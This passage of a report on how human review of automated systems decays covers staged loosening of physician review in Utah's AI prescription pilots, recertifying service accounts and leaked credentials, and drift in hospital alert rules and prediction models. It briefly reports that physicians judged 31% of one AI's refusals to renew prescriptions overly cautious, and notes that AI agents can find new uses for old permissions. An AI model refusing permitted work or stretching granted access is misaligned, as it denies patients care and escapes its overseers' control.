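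Risk tiers group systems by the harm they could do and give each group its own review interval. Maintworld points out that no one can tell from a criticality score of five out of ten alone whether to inspect every shift, every day or every month. But the inspection model can be used to calculate an interval if the organization estimates the harm in dollars. With the same review cost and fault rate as before, the intervals would be as follows.

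| Tier | Yearly cost of an undetected fault | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $2,000 | 2 years |
| Medium | $20,000 | 7.6 months |
| High | $200,000 | 2.4 months |

If the potential harm is ten times greater, the interval between reviews becomes about a third as long. Tiers based only on harm leave out the fault rate, so a payroll script that nobody has changed for years and an AI agent with frequent updates could end up in the same tier. The right tier for a system can also change. The invoice program in the earlier example belonged in a higher tier once the company raised its payment limit, but it would have stayed where it was unless someone reconsidered its tier. A new permission should therefore trigger a review of both the system and its tier.

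The three methods work best together. The tier sets the longest time a system can go without a full review, and triggers add smaller reviews in between.

### Planned loosening in Utah

Organizations sometimes plan in advance to make review lighter. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

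The pilot covers only topical treatments for adults and ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's description, adds the conditions for moving to the next stage: 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. This account describes the last stage differently, with physicians reviewing 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

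Either way, physicians end up examining a much smaller share of decisions, and that share alone would not distinguish Utah's planned reduction from review decay. Utah decided on the reduction beforehand, tied it to results and required someone to sign for it. When review decays without a plan, nobody makes that decision, so there is no record of evidence for reviewing less and no obvious point at which to object.

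In an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, review loosens after a set number of patients rather than a set amount of time. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

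However, Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the draft agreement had physicians reviewing all of them. The draft lets the state amend the safety plan in writing, so officials may have approved a version with less review. Because amendments can reduce review, anyone who audits a staged plan should ask for them as well as the original.

The conditions for moving on also provide less assurance than they seem to. Even if 3% of patients had a serious adverse event, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be about 5%. With 500 patients, the chance would be about the same if the rate were 0.6%. Physicians can also stop a bad prescription in the first stage, so they are partly responsible if no serious adverse events occur there.

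An agreement rate depends on which cases count as agreement. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The rate rises to 97% if agreement includes cases where a second physician found the renewal appropriate after the first had asked for more information. Only the higher rate would meet the acne pilot's 95% threshold.

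Sampling makes rare errors slow to find. Suppose the acne app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 200 were wrong on average, and physicians checked 10%. Their sample would have only about a 39% chance of including an error in a given month. Reviewing every case with a side effect would help find some errors, but not those that patients don't notice, such as a treatment that does nothing.

Months before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that this kind of staged plan could make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The last stage does work this way, by design, because physicians would save little time if they had to check every prescription indefinitely. Episodic review can be adequate for a low-risk treatment if the system has not changed since physicians checked every case.

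Doctronic's system may change. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew to be overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The company also hopes to add new drugs later. Agreement rates from before such a change would describe the old settings, just as eight clean reviews are a poor guide to a new model. The conditions that ABC News lists for the acne pilot are for moving forward. A staged plan also needs to return the affected prescriptions to full review when there is a new model, a new drug or a fall in agreement.

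## Reviewing permissions: service accounts and credentials

When an employee leaves, the personnel department should tell IT to close that person's accounts. A service account belongs to a program, so there is no resignation or transfer to prompt such a notice, and the account keeps its permissions until someone decides to remove them.

### How a service account gains access

An administrator creates a service account, gives it a credential and grants it permissions, often by adding it to a group. An account in a group has all the group's permissions, including any that someone adds later for another purpose. A developer stores the credential where the program that uses the account can read it.

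Permissions often start out too broad. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes developers who grant every permission "just to get things done" and plan to tighten them later, but frequently don't. Of the leaked GitHub tokens the company examined, 95% gave full access to the owner's code repositories.

People can also gain control over the account itself. DHS OIG's *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022), an audit of the US immigration agency by its department's inspector general, found 61 users who could reset the password of a highly privileged service account but had no need to. They had inherited the permission by mistake, and the agency didn't know. A later audit of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found that everyone on its network, more than 76,000 people,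 had access to a highly privileged service account. According to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, any of them could have changed account passwords and security settings. CBP blamed human error and an inability to track access changes accurately over time, among other things.

Suppose the analyst who wrote a nightly backup script leaves the company. IT closes the analyst's own account the same day, but the script keeps running under its service account. The analyst may still know that account's password, and perhaps nobody else knows why the script needs its permissions.

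A rule that disables inactive accounts won't help either, because the script logs in every night. USCIS relied on a 30-day rule of this kind to catch departed staff whom managers had failed to report. In the auditors' sample, 98 of 297 people who left kept their access for more than 24 hours. In 83 of those cases, the service desk had received late, incorrect or no notice. When it received proper notice, it generally closed accounts on time. Removal therefore depended mostly on someone sending the notice, and nobody has a reason to send one for a service account. An organization can prompt that notice by adding a line to its exit form for listing every service account the departing person owns or can log in to.

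### Recertifying a service account

An owner who recertifies a service account should base each decision to keep or remove a permission on what the program actually does.

1. List the permissions granted. Export them from the systems themselves, including those the account inherits from groups, and list everyone who can log in as the account or reset its password.
2. Compare them with the permissions used. The access logs show which ones the program has exercised, and how recently.
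3. Remove the difference. Also question any permission that the program uses but that nobody approved.
4. Renew the credential. Issue a new one, move the program to it, confirm from the logs that nothing still uses the old one, and then revoke the old one.

Here is how this might look for the invoice program from the earlier example, whose payment limit the company raised for one busy quarter and never lowered.

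| Permission granted | Use in the past 13 months | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Daily | Keep |
| Read purchase orders | Daily | Keep |
| Create payments of up to $20,000 | None above $5,000 since the busy quarter | Lower to $5,000 |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | None | Remove |

An owner's memory of what a credential can do is less reliable than the export in the first step. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of credentials exposed on websites, describes a developer of firmware for radio transmitters used in drones and toys. The developer told the researchers that an exposed credential could only read public code, but then checked and found that it gave full access, which an attacker could have used to tamper with the firmware.

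The second step needs at least a year of logs to catch yearly jobs, so the table uses 13 months. Microsoft's *Regularly check for and remove inactive user accounts in Active Directory* warns that service accounts might not log in for long periods. A US defence security rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Outdated or unused accounts on Windows Server 2025 must be removed* (2026), requires administrators to search for accounts inactive for 35 days, delete those that are no longer necessary, and disable the others until someone needs them. Administrators would have to enable a quarterly job's account four times a year, which is safer than leaving it enabled but easy to forget.

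Only renewing the credential stops the departed analyst from using the account. The first three steps limit what the account can do, but anyone who kept a copy of the old password can still use it until someone revokes it.

USCIS required service accounts to be recertified every year, but 84 of the 112 accounts that DHS OIG tested had gone more than a year without recertification, and eight of those had gone more than five years. The accounts were missed because USCIS ran its reviews through myAccess, a system that could recertify ordinary users but not service accounts. The auditors recommended either adding that function or reviewing the accounts by hand.

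They also found 653 service accounts with passwords more than a year old, although department policy required annual changes, and 338 of those passwords were more than five years old. A further 738 accounts allowed people to log in as the program, which makes it hard to tell who did what. (Some accounts may appear in more than one of these counts.)

The auditors examined the accounts directly, but only at one agency and at one time, so their figures can't be used to tell whether reviews were becoming rarer. Even a full set of completed forms would not have proved that the permissions were right, since a manager can approve every line without checking it.

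### How long leaked credentials keep working

There is more data on how long leaked credentials keep working than on other credentials, because outsiders can find leaked ones. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for credentials and tests whether they work. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the share of valid credentials from each year that still worked when the company retested them in January 2026.

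These figures do not follow one group of credentials for four years, so they are not a single survival curve. If they did follow one group, the share removed in each year would be one minus the ratio of that year's figure to the previous year's. For the second year, that would be 1 − 70/77, or about 9%.

| Year found | Still valid in January 2026 | Implied removal during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | 23% (first year) |
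| 2024 | 70% | 9% (second year) |
| 2023 | 66% | 6% (third year) |
| 2022 | 64% | 3% (fourth year) |

The curve joins four different groups of credentials, so it does not by itself show that owners deal with almost a quarter of leaked credentials in the first year and then practically stop, which would be a striking example of decay.

GitGuardian had also checked the 2022 credentials in January 2025, which allows a direct test of the curve. Nearly 70% were still valid then, and just over 64% were valid a year later. Using these rounded figures, owners removed about 9% (1 − 64/70) of the remaining credentials in that year, three times the 3% implied by the curve. Rounding could bring the 9% down to about 7%, still more than double the 3%.

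The two methods disagree because the 3% comes from comparing the 2022 credentials with the 2023 ones, and owners had removed the 2023 ones faster. When the 2022 group was as old as the 2023 group is in the table, 70% of it was still valid, compared with 66% for the 2023 group. The ratio behind the curve's last step can be split into two parts:

64/66 = (64/70) × (70/66) ≈ 0.914 × 1.061 ≈ 0.970

The first factor is the real change in the 2022 group over a year, a fall of about 9%. The second is the difference between the two groups at the same age, which hides about two-thirds of that fall.

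A change in the kinds of credential that people leak could explain some of the difference. GitGuardian's *Why Exposed Secrets Stay Valid* reports that between 2023 and 2024, cloud credentials rose from just under 10% to almost 16% of those still valid, while database credentials fell from over 13% to less than 7%. In early 2024, GitHub also began blocking some recognizable credentials by default before developers could publish them. Each year's group therefore contains a different mix of credentials, and some kinds are much easier to replace than others.

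The rate does slow somewhat within the 2022 group. If those leaks happened evenly through 2022, they were about two and a half years old on average in January 2025. Losing 30% over that time is about 13% a year, followed by about 9% in the next year. The drop from 13% to 9% is much smaller than the drop from 23% to 3%, and it could happen without anyone becoming less diligent, because owners probably replace the easy credentials first.

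If removal continued at 9% a year, half of the remaining 2022 credentials would be gone in a little under eight years, but at 3% it would take more than 22 years.

Neither rate applies directly to service accounts in general. The leak data could make ordinary practice look worse than it is, because leaked credentials come from people who made a mistake, and some belong to hobby projects or test systems rather than to organizations with review procedures. The data could also make ordinary practice look better than it is, because a leak is an unusually good reason to replace a credential, and GitGuardian automatically emails developers when it detects one. The owner of a service account whose password has stayed private for five years gets no such warning.

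Demir and colleagues provide an independent check on how owners respond to a warning. They found 1,748 valid credentials on websites, which had been public for 12 months on average, and emailed the organizations responsible. The number of credentials that still worked fell from 1,175 to 865 in two weeks, and to 660 after almost six months. So 56% of them survived a direct warning from security researchers. (The starting number is below 1,748 probably because some services blocked the researchers' automatic checks.)

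Many owners took the credential off the page without revoking it. In two weeks, the number visible on websites halved, while the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Anyone who had copied a credential before it was taken down could still use it unless the owner revoked it. Owners revoked 55% of the credentials for Amazon's cloud, but only one credential each for the messaging service Telegram and the link shortener Bitly. Because services differ this much, a modest change in the mix of leaks could alter a year's survival figure.

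### Survey answers and audits of inactive accounts

Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders commissioned by a security vendor, reports that only 34% of organizations regularly audit service accounts and other non-human identities or rotate (replace) their credentials. The figure is this low because "regularly" means weekly or more often. Another 37.7% said they do it quarterly and 19.7% every six months, so about 92% of the organizations would meet the annual requirement at USCIS.

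That is hard to reconcile with the USCIS audit, where only a quarter of the tested accounts had been reviewed within the year. The question's wording probably explains some of the difference. An organization that checks ten of its thousand service accounts every week could truthfully answer "weekly". So could one that changes passwords automatically and never looks at permissions, because the question combines rotating with auditing.

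Credential rotation looks worse when measured by the share of credentials each organization covers. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) found that only 8% of organizations rotate more than three-quarters of their non-human credentials every 90 days, and 59% rotate fewer than half that often. Vendors sponsored this survey too, but had no role in its design or analysis. Ninety days is a demanding standard, so these figures don't show how many credentials go unchanged for years.

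Government audits are better evidence, but most of their figures on neglected accounts are for accounts held by people. The table draws on Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023), Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (2026), Government Executive (2023), and Nextgov's *Watchdog Knocks State Department for Thousands of Zombie Accounts*. The last row uses the vendor Veza's own data, as reported in Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*.

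| Organization | Finding | Accounts covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 159 of 190 departed staff had access after their last day | Human | Nextgov, on an audit |
| CBP | 20% of sampled employee accounts not closed promptly after departure | Human | Jamison, on an audit |
| Interior Department | 6,243 active accounts unused for more than 45 days, against policy | Active accounts generally | Government Executive, on an audit |
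| State Department | 2,601 of 40,794 accounts still enabled after 90 days without use | Users, mailboxes and services | Nextgov, on an audit |
| Veza's dataset | 38% of users at login providers inactive for at least 90 days | Mostly human | Help Net Security, on vendor data |

At the State Department, 1,932 of the neglected accounts had been idle for more than a year. The department relied on individual administrators to disable accounts by hand. It rejected the inspector general's recommendations, citing its smart-card logins and a monthly clean-up of inactive accounts, which the auditors called ineffective.

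We can learn little about service accounts from these figures because, as with scheduled scripts, recent activity doesn't show whether anyone still needs the program. The CBP audit is more relevant. According to Jamison, the agency couldn't identify every privileged account on its network or verify that the required reviews had taken place. Its access management system didn't cover all applications, so the agency had an incomplete view of service accounts.

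### Why known problems stay unfixed

Bad credentials are often easier to find than to replace. GitGuardian argues that many teams leave leaked credentials alone because replacing them might break whatever depends on them. Developers copy credentials into build systems, shared settings and several code repositories, and any program still using an old credential stops working once someone revokes it.

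The company examined data stolen in an attack on 6,943 developers' computers and build servers, and found that each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Suppose an engineer has to update eight copies and has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is 0.95^8, or about 66%, which leaves about a one in three chance of missing a copy and possibly causing an outage.

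Whether that risk is worth taking depends on who bears it. Suppose an outage costs $10,000, which makes the expected cost of renewal about $3,400. Suppose also that leaving the credential alone carries a 2% yearly chance of a theft that costs the organization $500,000. Renewal prevents an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so the organization should go ahead. But if the team responsible would bear the whole cost of an outage and only 4% of the cost of a theft, it would take on an expected cost of $3,400 to avoid an expected loss of $400 a year. An outage also happens immediately and can be traced to the person who made the change.

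HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access* reports that three US agencies, including USCIS, did not apply required security settings and updates because they worried about the effect on operations. But auditors attributed the old service account passwords at USCIS to a type of account that doesn't manage its own password, which made changing the passwords inefficient.

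Demir and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why an owner would remove a credential from a page without revoking it: the owner thought removal was enough, the credential was unused or harmless, or it served several purposes and was too hard to replace. The researchers couldn't tell how common each reason was.

Renewing credentials may also be less painful than people expect. In interviews for *Pushed by Accident* (2022), ten developers who had leaked credentials said they had revoked or updated them, while three had done neither. Five called the process cumbersome, but nine said it had generally worked well. The sample is small, and developers who caused a serious outage might be less willing to talk about it.

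Overlapping the old and new credentials removes much of the danger. If both work for a month, the engineer can see from the logs which programs still use the old one and update them before revoking it. A job that runs once a year may still fail months later, so the engineer should record the change where anyone investigating the failure will find it.

### Comparing the remedies

Short-lived credentials do most to limit the damage from theft. Each time a program runs, it proves its identity to a central service and receives a credential that expires soon, perhaps in an hour. A thief who steals a credential at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour credential and six months for one that staff renew yearly. There is also no permanent password that an employee could use after leaving. Amazon's and Google's clouds offer this method, but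 GitGuardian notes that older systems often can't use it.

Short-lived credentials don't correct excessive permissions, though. The invoice program would receive a new credential every hour and could still edit suppliers' bank details. An abandoned program would keep its access indefinitely because its credentials would keep being renewed.

Automatic expiry suits systems that need a lasting password. TIGTA's *Active Directory Oversight Needs Improvement*, an audit of the US tax agency, recommended setting service account passwords to expire. If a person has to renew the password, missing the date can stop the program that uses it, so organizations may choose very long lifetimes. One organization told GitGuardian that it issued credentials lasting two years because its tools couldn't warn it before a credential expired.

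Microsoft's managed service accounts change their passwords automatically, so staff don't miss the date for doing it. They also stop people from logging in as the program. DHS OIG recommended that USCIS use these accounts or other controls with the same effect. They would fix the old passwords but not the 84 missed recertifications. Automatic password changes also remove an occasion when someone might have asked whether the program still needed its access.

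An organization can restore the occasion for review by making permissions expire unless the owner renews them. If nobody responds, the account loses access. For payroll or backups, where a sudden stop could do serious harm, the organization should also warn a second person well before the permissions expire.

Removing unused permissions limits the damage from both theft and error. It is usually the least risky change, because a program rarely fails for lack of a permission it never uses, and nobody has to trace copies of a password first. CBP revoked all the excessive privileges its auditors had identified and gave the auditors evidence of this in April and July 2026. It makes sense to remove unused permissions first, starting with accounts that can move money or change other accounts' access, then introduce short-lived credentials where the systems allow them, and change the remaining passwords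 on a schedule. AI agents also log in through service accounts, so the same steps apply to them, but an agent can find a new use for an old permission without anyone changing its code.

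## Reviewing behaviour: prediction models and alert rules in hospitals

Recertification can confirm that a system has only the permissions it needs, but a system with the right permissions can still do its job badly. Some of the best evidence on how this happens comes from hospitals, which run many alert rules and prediction models. Their electronic record systems usually log every alert, so researchers can work out how often a rule fired five years ago, before anyone suspected a fault. Hospitals also record what later happened to each patient, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with the outcomes.

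### How a rule fails when nobody edits it

An alert rule can fail even though its text has not changed since the hospital approved it, because its condition refers to other parts of the record system. Suppose a hospital wants to warn doctors who prescribe a blood thinner to a patient with no recent kidney test. The rule might show the warning when a doctor orders drug 4471 and the patient has no result for test 208 in the past 90 days. If the pharmacy replaces entry 4471 with 5120, the first half of the condition never matches again and the warning stops appearing. If the laboratory gives the kidney test a new code instead, the second half soon becomes true for everyone, and the warning appears even for patients who had the test yesterday.

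*Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016) summarises a 2016 case series by Wright and colleagues on four faulty alerts in a record system that a hospital had built itself. Only one of the faults, an accidental change to the alert's logic, was in the alert itself. The other three alerts failed because of a new code for a laboratory test, a change to the drug dictionary, and a programming error in the underlying software.

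Wright and colleagues also asked 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software, whether similar faults had happened in their systems, and 27 said yes. Such faults are therefore widespread, but the answers don't show how often they happen, because an officer would say yes whether the hospital had one fault in ten years or one every month.

Prediction models have the same weakness, and they can also become less accurate when the hospital admits sicker people or doctors order a blood test less often, because developers fit them to past patients. The model will still produce a score for every patient, and nothing on the screen will show that its accuracy has dropped.

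### What hospitals report about their own models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Hospital Association's (AHA) annual survey of hospitals' information technology, which the US government funds. It reports that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, including 58% that did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they did so for none.

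The 18% is worrying because AHA asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology to complete the survey. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, either nobody does or a clinical department does it without telling the people who could fix a fault.

The 79% is also a generous measure, because the question covered "evaluation or monitoring" of accuracy, bias or impact and set no time limit. A hospital could answer yes if it had run one check a month after launch, or had a dashboard that nobody opened. The answers therefore show at most how many hospitals had done some evaluation or monitoring. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as hospital size and location, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had no monitoring to report.

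Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Sharing accountability this way could mean careful oversight, but it may also leave a model without an owner who can switch it off.

There is no trend data yet on monitoring after introduction, because the AHA first asked about it in 2024. The share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. These increases do not rule out review decay, because a hospital that tests every new model once and never checks it again would also contribute to them.

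Published figures for 2023 differ, probably because the studies define checking differently. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on the hospital's own data. A Health Affairs study, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, put this at 61%. The 80% includes hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models. Leaving those out gives 63%, and for bias the stricter figure is 44% in both studies. Two of the Health Affairs researchers used the stricter definition again in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which counted a hospital as evaluating its models only if it checked most or all of them.

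The newest national data come from the 2025 survey. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recorded conversations with patients. Their study covers adoption but not monitoring. The questionnaire (AHA, 2025) again included the question about evaluation after introduction, with a separate version for generative AI. The answers would allow a first comparison with 2024, though many of the generative tools were probably too new for their reviews to have lapsed.

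### Faults that nobody had noticed

To find out how common faults are, someone has to examine all the rules, including those nobody has complained about. Kassakian did this at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital in Portland, by plotting how often each of 226 alert rules fired between January 2010 and July 2015. Twenty-one of the plots showed a change that looked wrong. Kassakian then searched change records and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinic staff about each one. Four of the changes were caused by faults, nine remained unexplained, and eight had innocent explanations, such as the end of a drug shortage.

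| Purpose of the alert | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct orders for the blood thinner enoxaparin to a standard form | Pharmacy staff rebuilt the drug list and left out the entry that set off the alert | From 60–100 alerts a month to fewer than 10 |
| Remind staff to give a flu vaccine before a patient goes home | Nobody switched the alert on for the season | Silent in two of five winters |
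| Ask for the height of patients with blood cancer, which affects chemotherapy doses | Staff closed the clinic's department code while the clinic carried on | Silent from March 2014 |
| Prompt doctors to prescribe anti-clotting drugs for heart disease | Staff edited the alert to accept more kinds of drug | At least twice as many alerts, from about 200 a month |

Only the heart disease alert went wrong after an edit. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, and the pharmacy specialists involved could not explain why the number rose instead. The cause of the enoxaparin fault is also less certain than it seems, because Kassakian dates the fall to May 2015 but the new drug list to July.

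Kassakian writes that no analyst or user had identified any of the four before the study. The height alert did not fire for at least 16 months, so any review of it in that time was either careless or did not check whether it was firing. Missing alerts are hard for users to notice, because a doctor who sees no warning will normally assume there is nothing to warn about.

The hospital had something like a review trigger for the height alert. Closing the department code sent the analysts a notice, but they received more than 200 notices a month and had to judge for themselves which ones affected their work. For the flu alert, the hospital relied on one analyst's memory, and that analyst was on leave both times the alert stayed off.

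Four faults in 226 rules is a rate of about 1.8%, or 5.8% if all nine unexplained changes were also faults. The true rate could be even higher, because Kassakian investigated only rules whose plots looked odd and included only those still active at the end, which excluded any alert that staff had retired because it was broken. The nine changes stayed unexplained partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it. Saving the old versions would have made these changes much easier to investigate.

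Two of the unexplained cases show how a forgotten rule can waste work. An alert about which service should admit members of a certain health plan stopped in September 2012. In late 2015, staff launched a nearly identical alert, built by an analyst who did not know the old one existed. The psychiatry department was likewise planning a reminder about blood tests that another alert already covered.

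### Detecting a change with a control chart

Examining plots by eye takes too long for a hospital with thousands of rules. A control chart automates much of the checking. It shows the count for each day, week or month, with a line at the average and a limit on either side. A count outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

If alerts occur independently and at a steady average rate, their counts follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average. For an average count of *c*, the usual limits are therefore:

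*c* ± 3√*c*

For an alert that fires 100 times a day, the standard deviation is 10 and the limits are 70 and 130. A count of 60 is four standard deviations below the average and would happen by chance on about one day in 90,000, so staff could start looking for a cause the next morning.

The method doesn't work for an alert that fires once a week on average, because the lower limit would be 1 − 3 = −2 and no count can be below that. Staff can instead work out how many weeks in a row without an alert would be unlikely to occur by chance. The probability of *k* such weeks is e^(−*k*).

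| Silent weeks in a row | Probability if the alert still works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

One silent week is very weak evidence that the alert is broken, but a working alert has less than a 1% chance of staying silent for five weeks, so someone should test it at that point. A test as strict as the three-standard-deviation limit would require seven silent weeks. Staff can check a rare but important alert faster by creating a fictional patient who meets its conditions and seeing whether it fires.

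Small changes need a different test. If an alert falls from 100 a day to 90, it will take about 11 weeks on average before a day's count drops below 70. A common additional test is to check for eight days in a row on the same side of the average, which would detect this fall in about 19 days. But an alert whose rate hasn't changed will also produce such a run about once every 255 days, so a hospital that charted 226 different alerts every day would get nearly one false alarm a day from this test alone.

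These alarms can create a lot of work. In Kassakian's study, 154 of the 226 rules had histories steady enough for a control chart. With three tests (the two above and one more), the charts flagged 62 of the 154, including 18 of the 19 in this group that Kassakian had picked out by eye. Three of the 62 were confirmed faults (the flu alert was too seasonal to chart), so staff would have investigated about 21 rules for each confirmed fault. Some of the unexplained changes may also have been faults, which would lower that number.

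A hospital can reduce the false alarms. Many alerts fire less often at weekends, so it should compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks. It should calculate the limits from a period when staff know the alert worked. Kassakian had to use the whole history, including the faulty months. Staff should also mark planned changes on the chart and start a new average after each one. Because patients arrive in clusters, counts often vary more than the formula assumes. Limits based on the variation in past counts are then safer.

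### Alerts that staff nearly always dismiss

A control chart detects only change, so it won't flag an alert that was useless from the start. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for such alerts at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user and counted how often people overrode them, meaning dismissed them without acting on them, from January to June 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

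Eight of the 11 alerts fired at a steady rate throughout, and staff overrode them between 86% and 99% of the time. The most frequent one reminds doctors that nobody has verified which medicines a patient takes at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff acted on it about 1.2% of the time. According to the hospital's experts, it fires when a doctor opens the list of home medicines before the pharmacist has finished with it, so doctors often see the alert when they can't usefully act on it.

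Mayo's review procedure concentrated on new alerts, requiring anyone who proposed one to report on its value within three months of its introduction. An alert that passed this review could then interrupt people for years. The committee in charge has since added dashboards for continuing checks. Al Wahsh and colleagues don't report the eight alerts' ages or early override rates, so the study can't show whether staff gradually stopped responding or ignored the alerts from the beginning.

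A hospital may keep an alert that staff usually override because a regulation requires it, not because the hospital forgot to review it. A panel of more than 30 staff, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical analysts, attributed four of the eight alerts to regulatory requirements, such as documenting blood transfusions. Staff overrode three of these 86% of the time and the fourth 96%, compared with 97% to 99% for the other four. Removing the regulatory alerts because of their override rates might break a rule. But people can also cite regulation to end a discussion, so a reviewer should ask which rule applies and whether it requires an interruption. A list that staff complete before discharge might satisfy the same rule and annoy them much less.

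The other three alerts had started firing much more often. One of them warns that a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its firings jumped in April 2023, though technical staff found no error in its logic and no edits during the study period. The increase coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the precautions staff had to take. Hospital staff had designed the alert as a monitoring list for infection control specialists, and someone later extended it to interrupt nurses, who felt this work was outside their role. The expert panel didn't recognise the alert. The researchers recommended showing it only to the specialists.

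### Prediction models over two years

Reviewing a prediction model means comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a patient who goes on to have the outcome received a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still overestimate everyone's risk.

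*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody retrained them or changed their settings in that time. The table gives the AUROC and the calibration slope, which should be 1 and is lower when a model's predictions are too extreme. Each cell shows the values before launch, in the first six months, and afterwards.

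| What the model predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes in the month after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, the sepsis model's ranking was almost as good as before launch, but its probabilities were already off. For the later period, Kopanitsa reports a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of −0.41. If both describe the same fitted line, then:

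log-odds of actual risk = −0.41 + 0.69 × log-odds of predicted risk

The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. By this formula, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 63%, and those with a predicted risk of 5%, about 8%. If the hospital calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, errors like these change which patients a doctor sees.

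Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually worsens before discrimination does. The scan model is an exception, because its AUROC fell noticeably in the first six months while its calibration slope was still within statistical error of 1. A hospital that tracked only one of the two measures would have been slow to notice a problem in at least one of these models.

This is unusually direct evidence that models can get worse without being edited, but it comes from one author and one organisation. Kopanitsa also excluded models that staff had retrained or adjusted, so the results cover only four unchanged models and can't be used to estimate how many hospital models decline.

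### Waiting for outcomes

A reviewer can count alerts on the same day, but has to wait to learn whether a prediction was right. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took one to three days to become available for the intensive care model, up to two weeks for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for the outpatient diagnoses.

The reviewer then needs enough cases. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients whose actual risk has risen to 13%. With *n* patients, the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/*n*). The three-percentage-point difference equals three standard deviations only when *n* reaches 900. A hospital with 100 such patients a month would need nine months of data, and would then have to wait for the last patients' outcomes.

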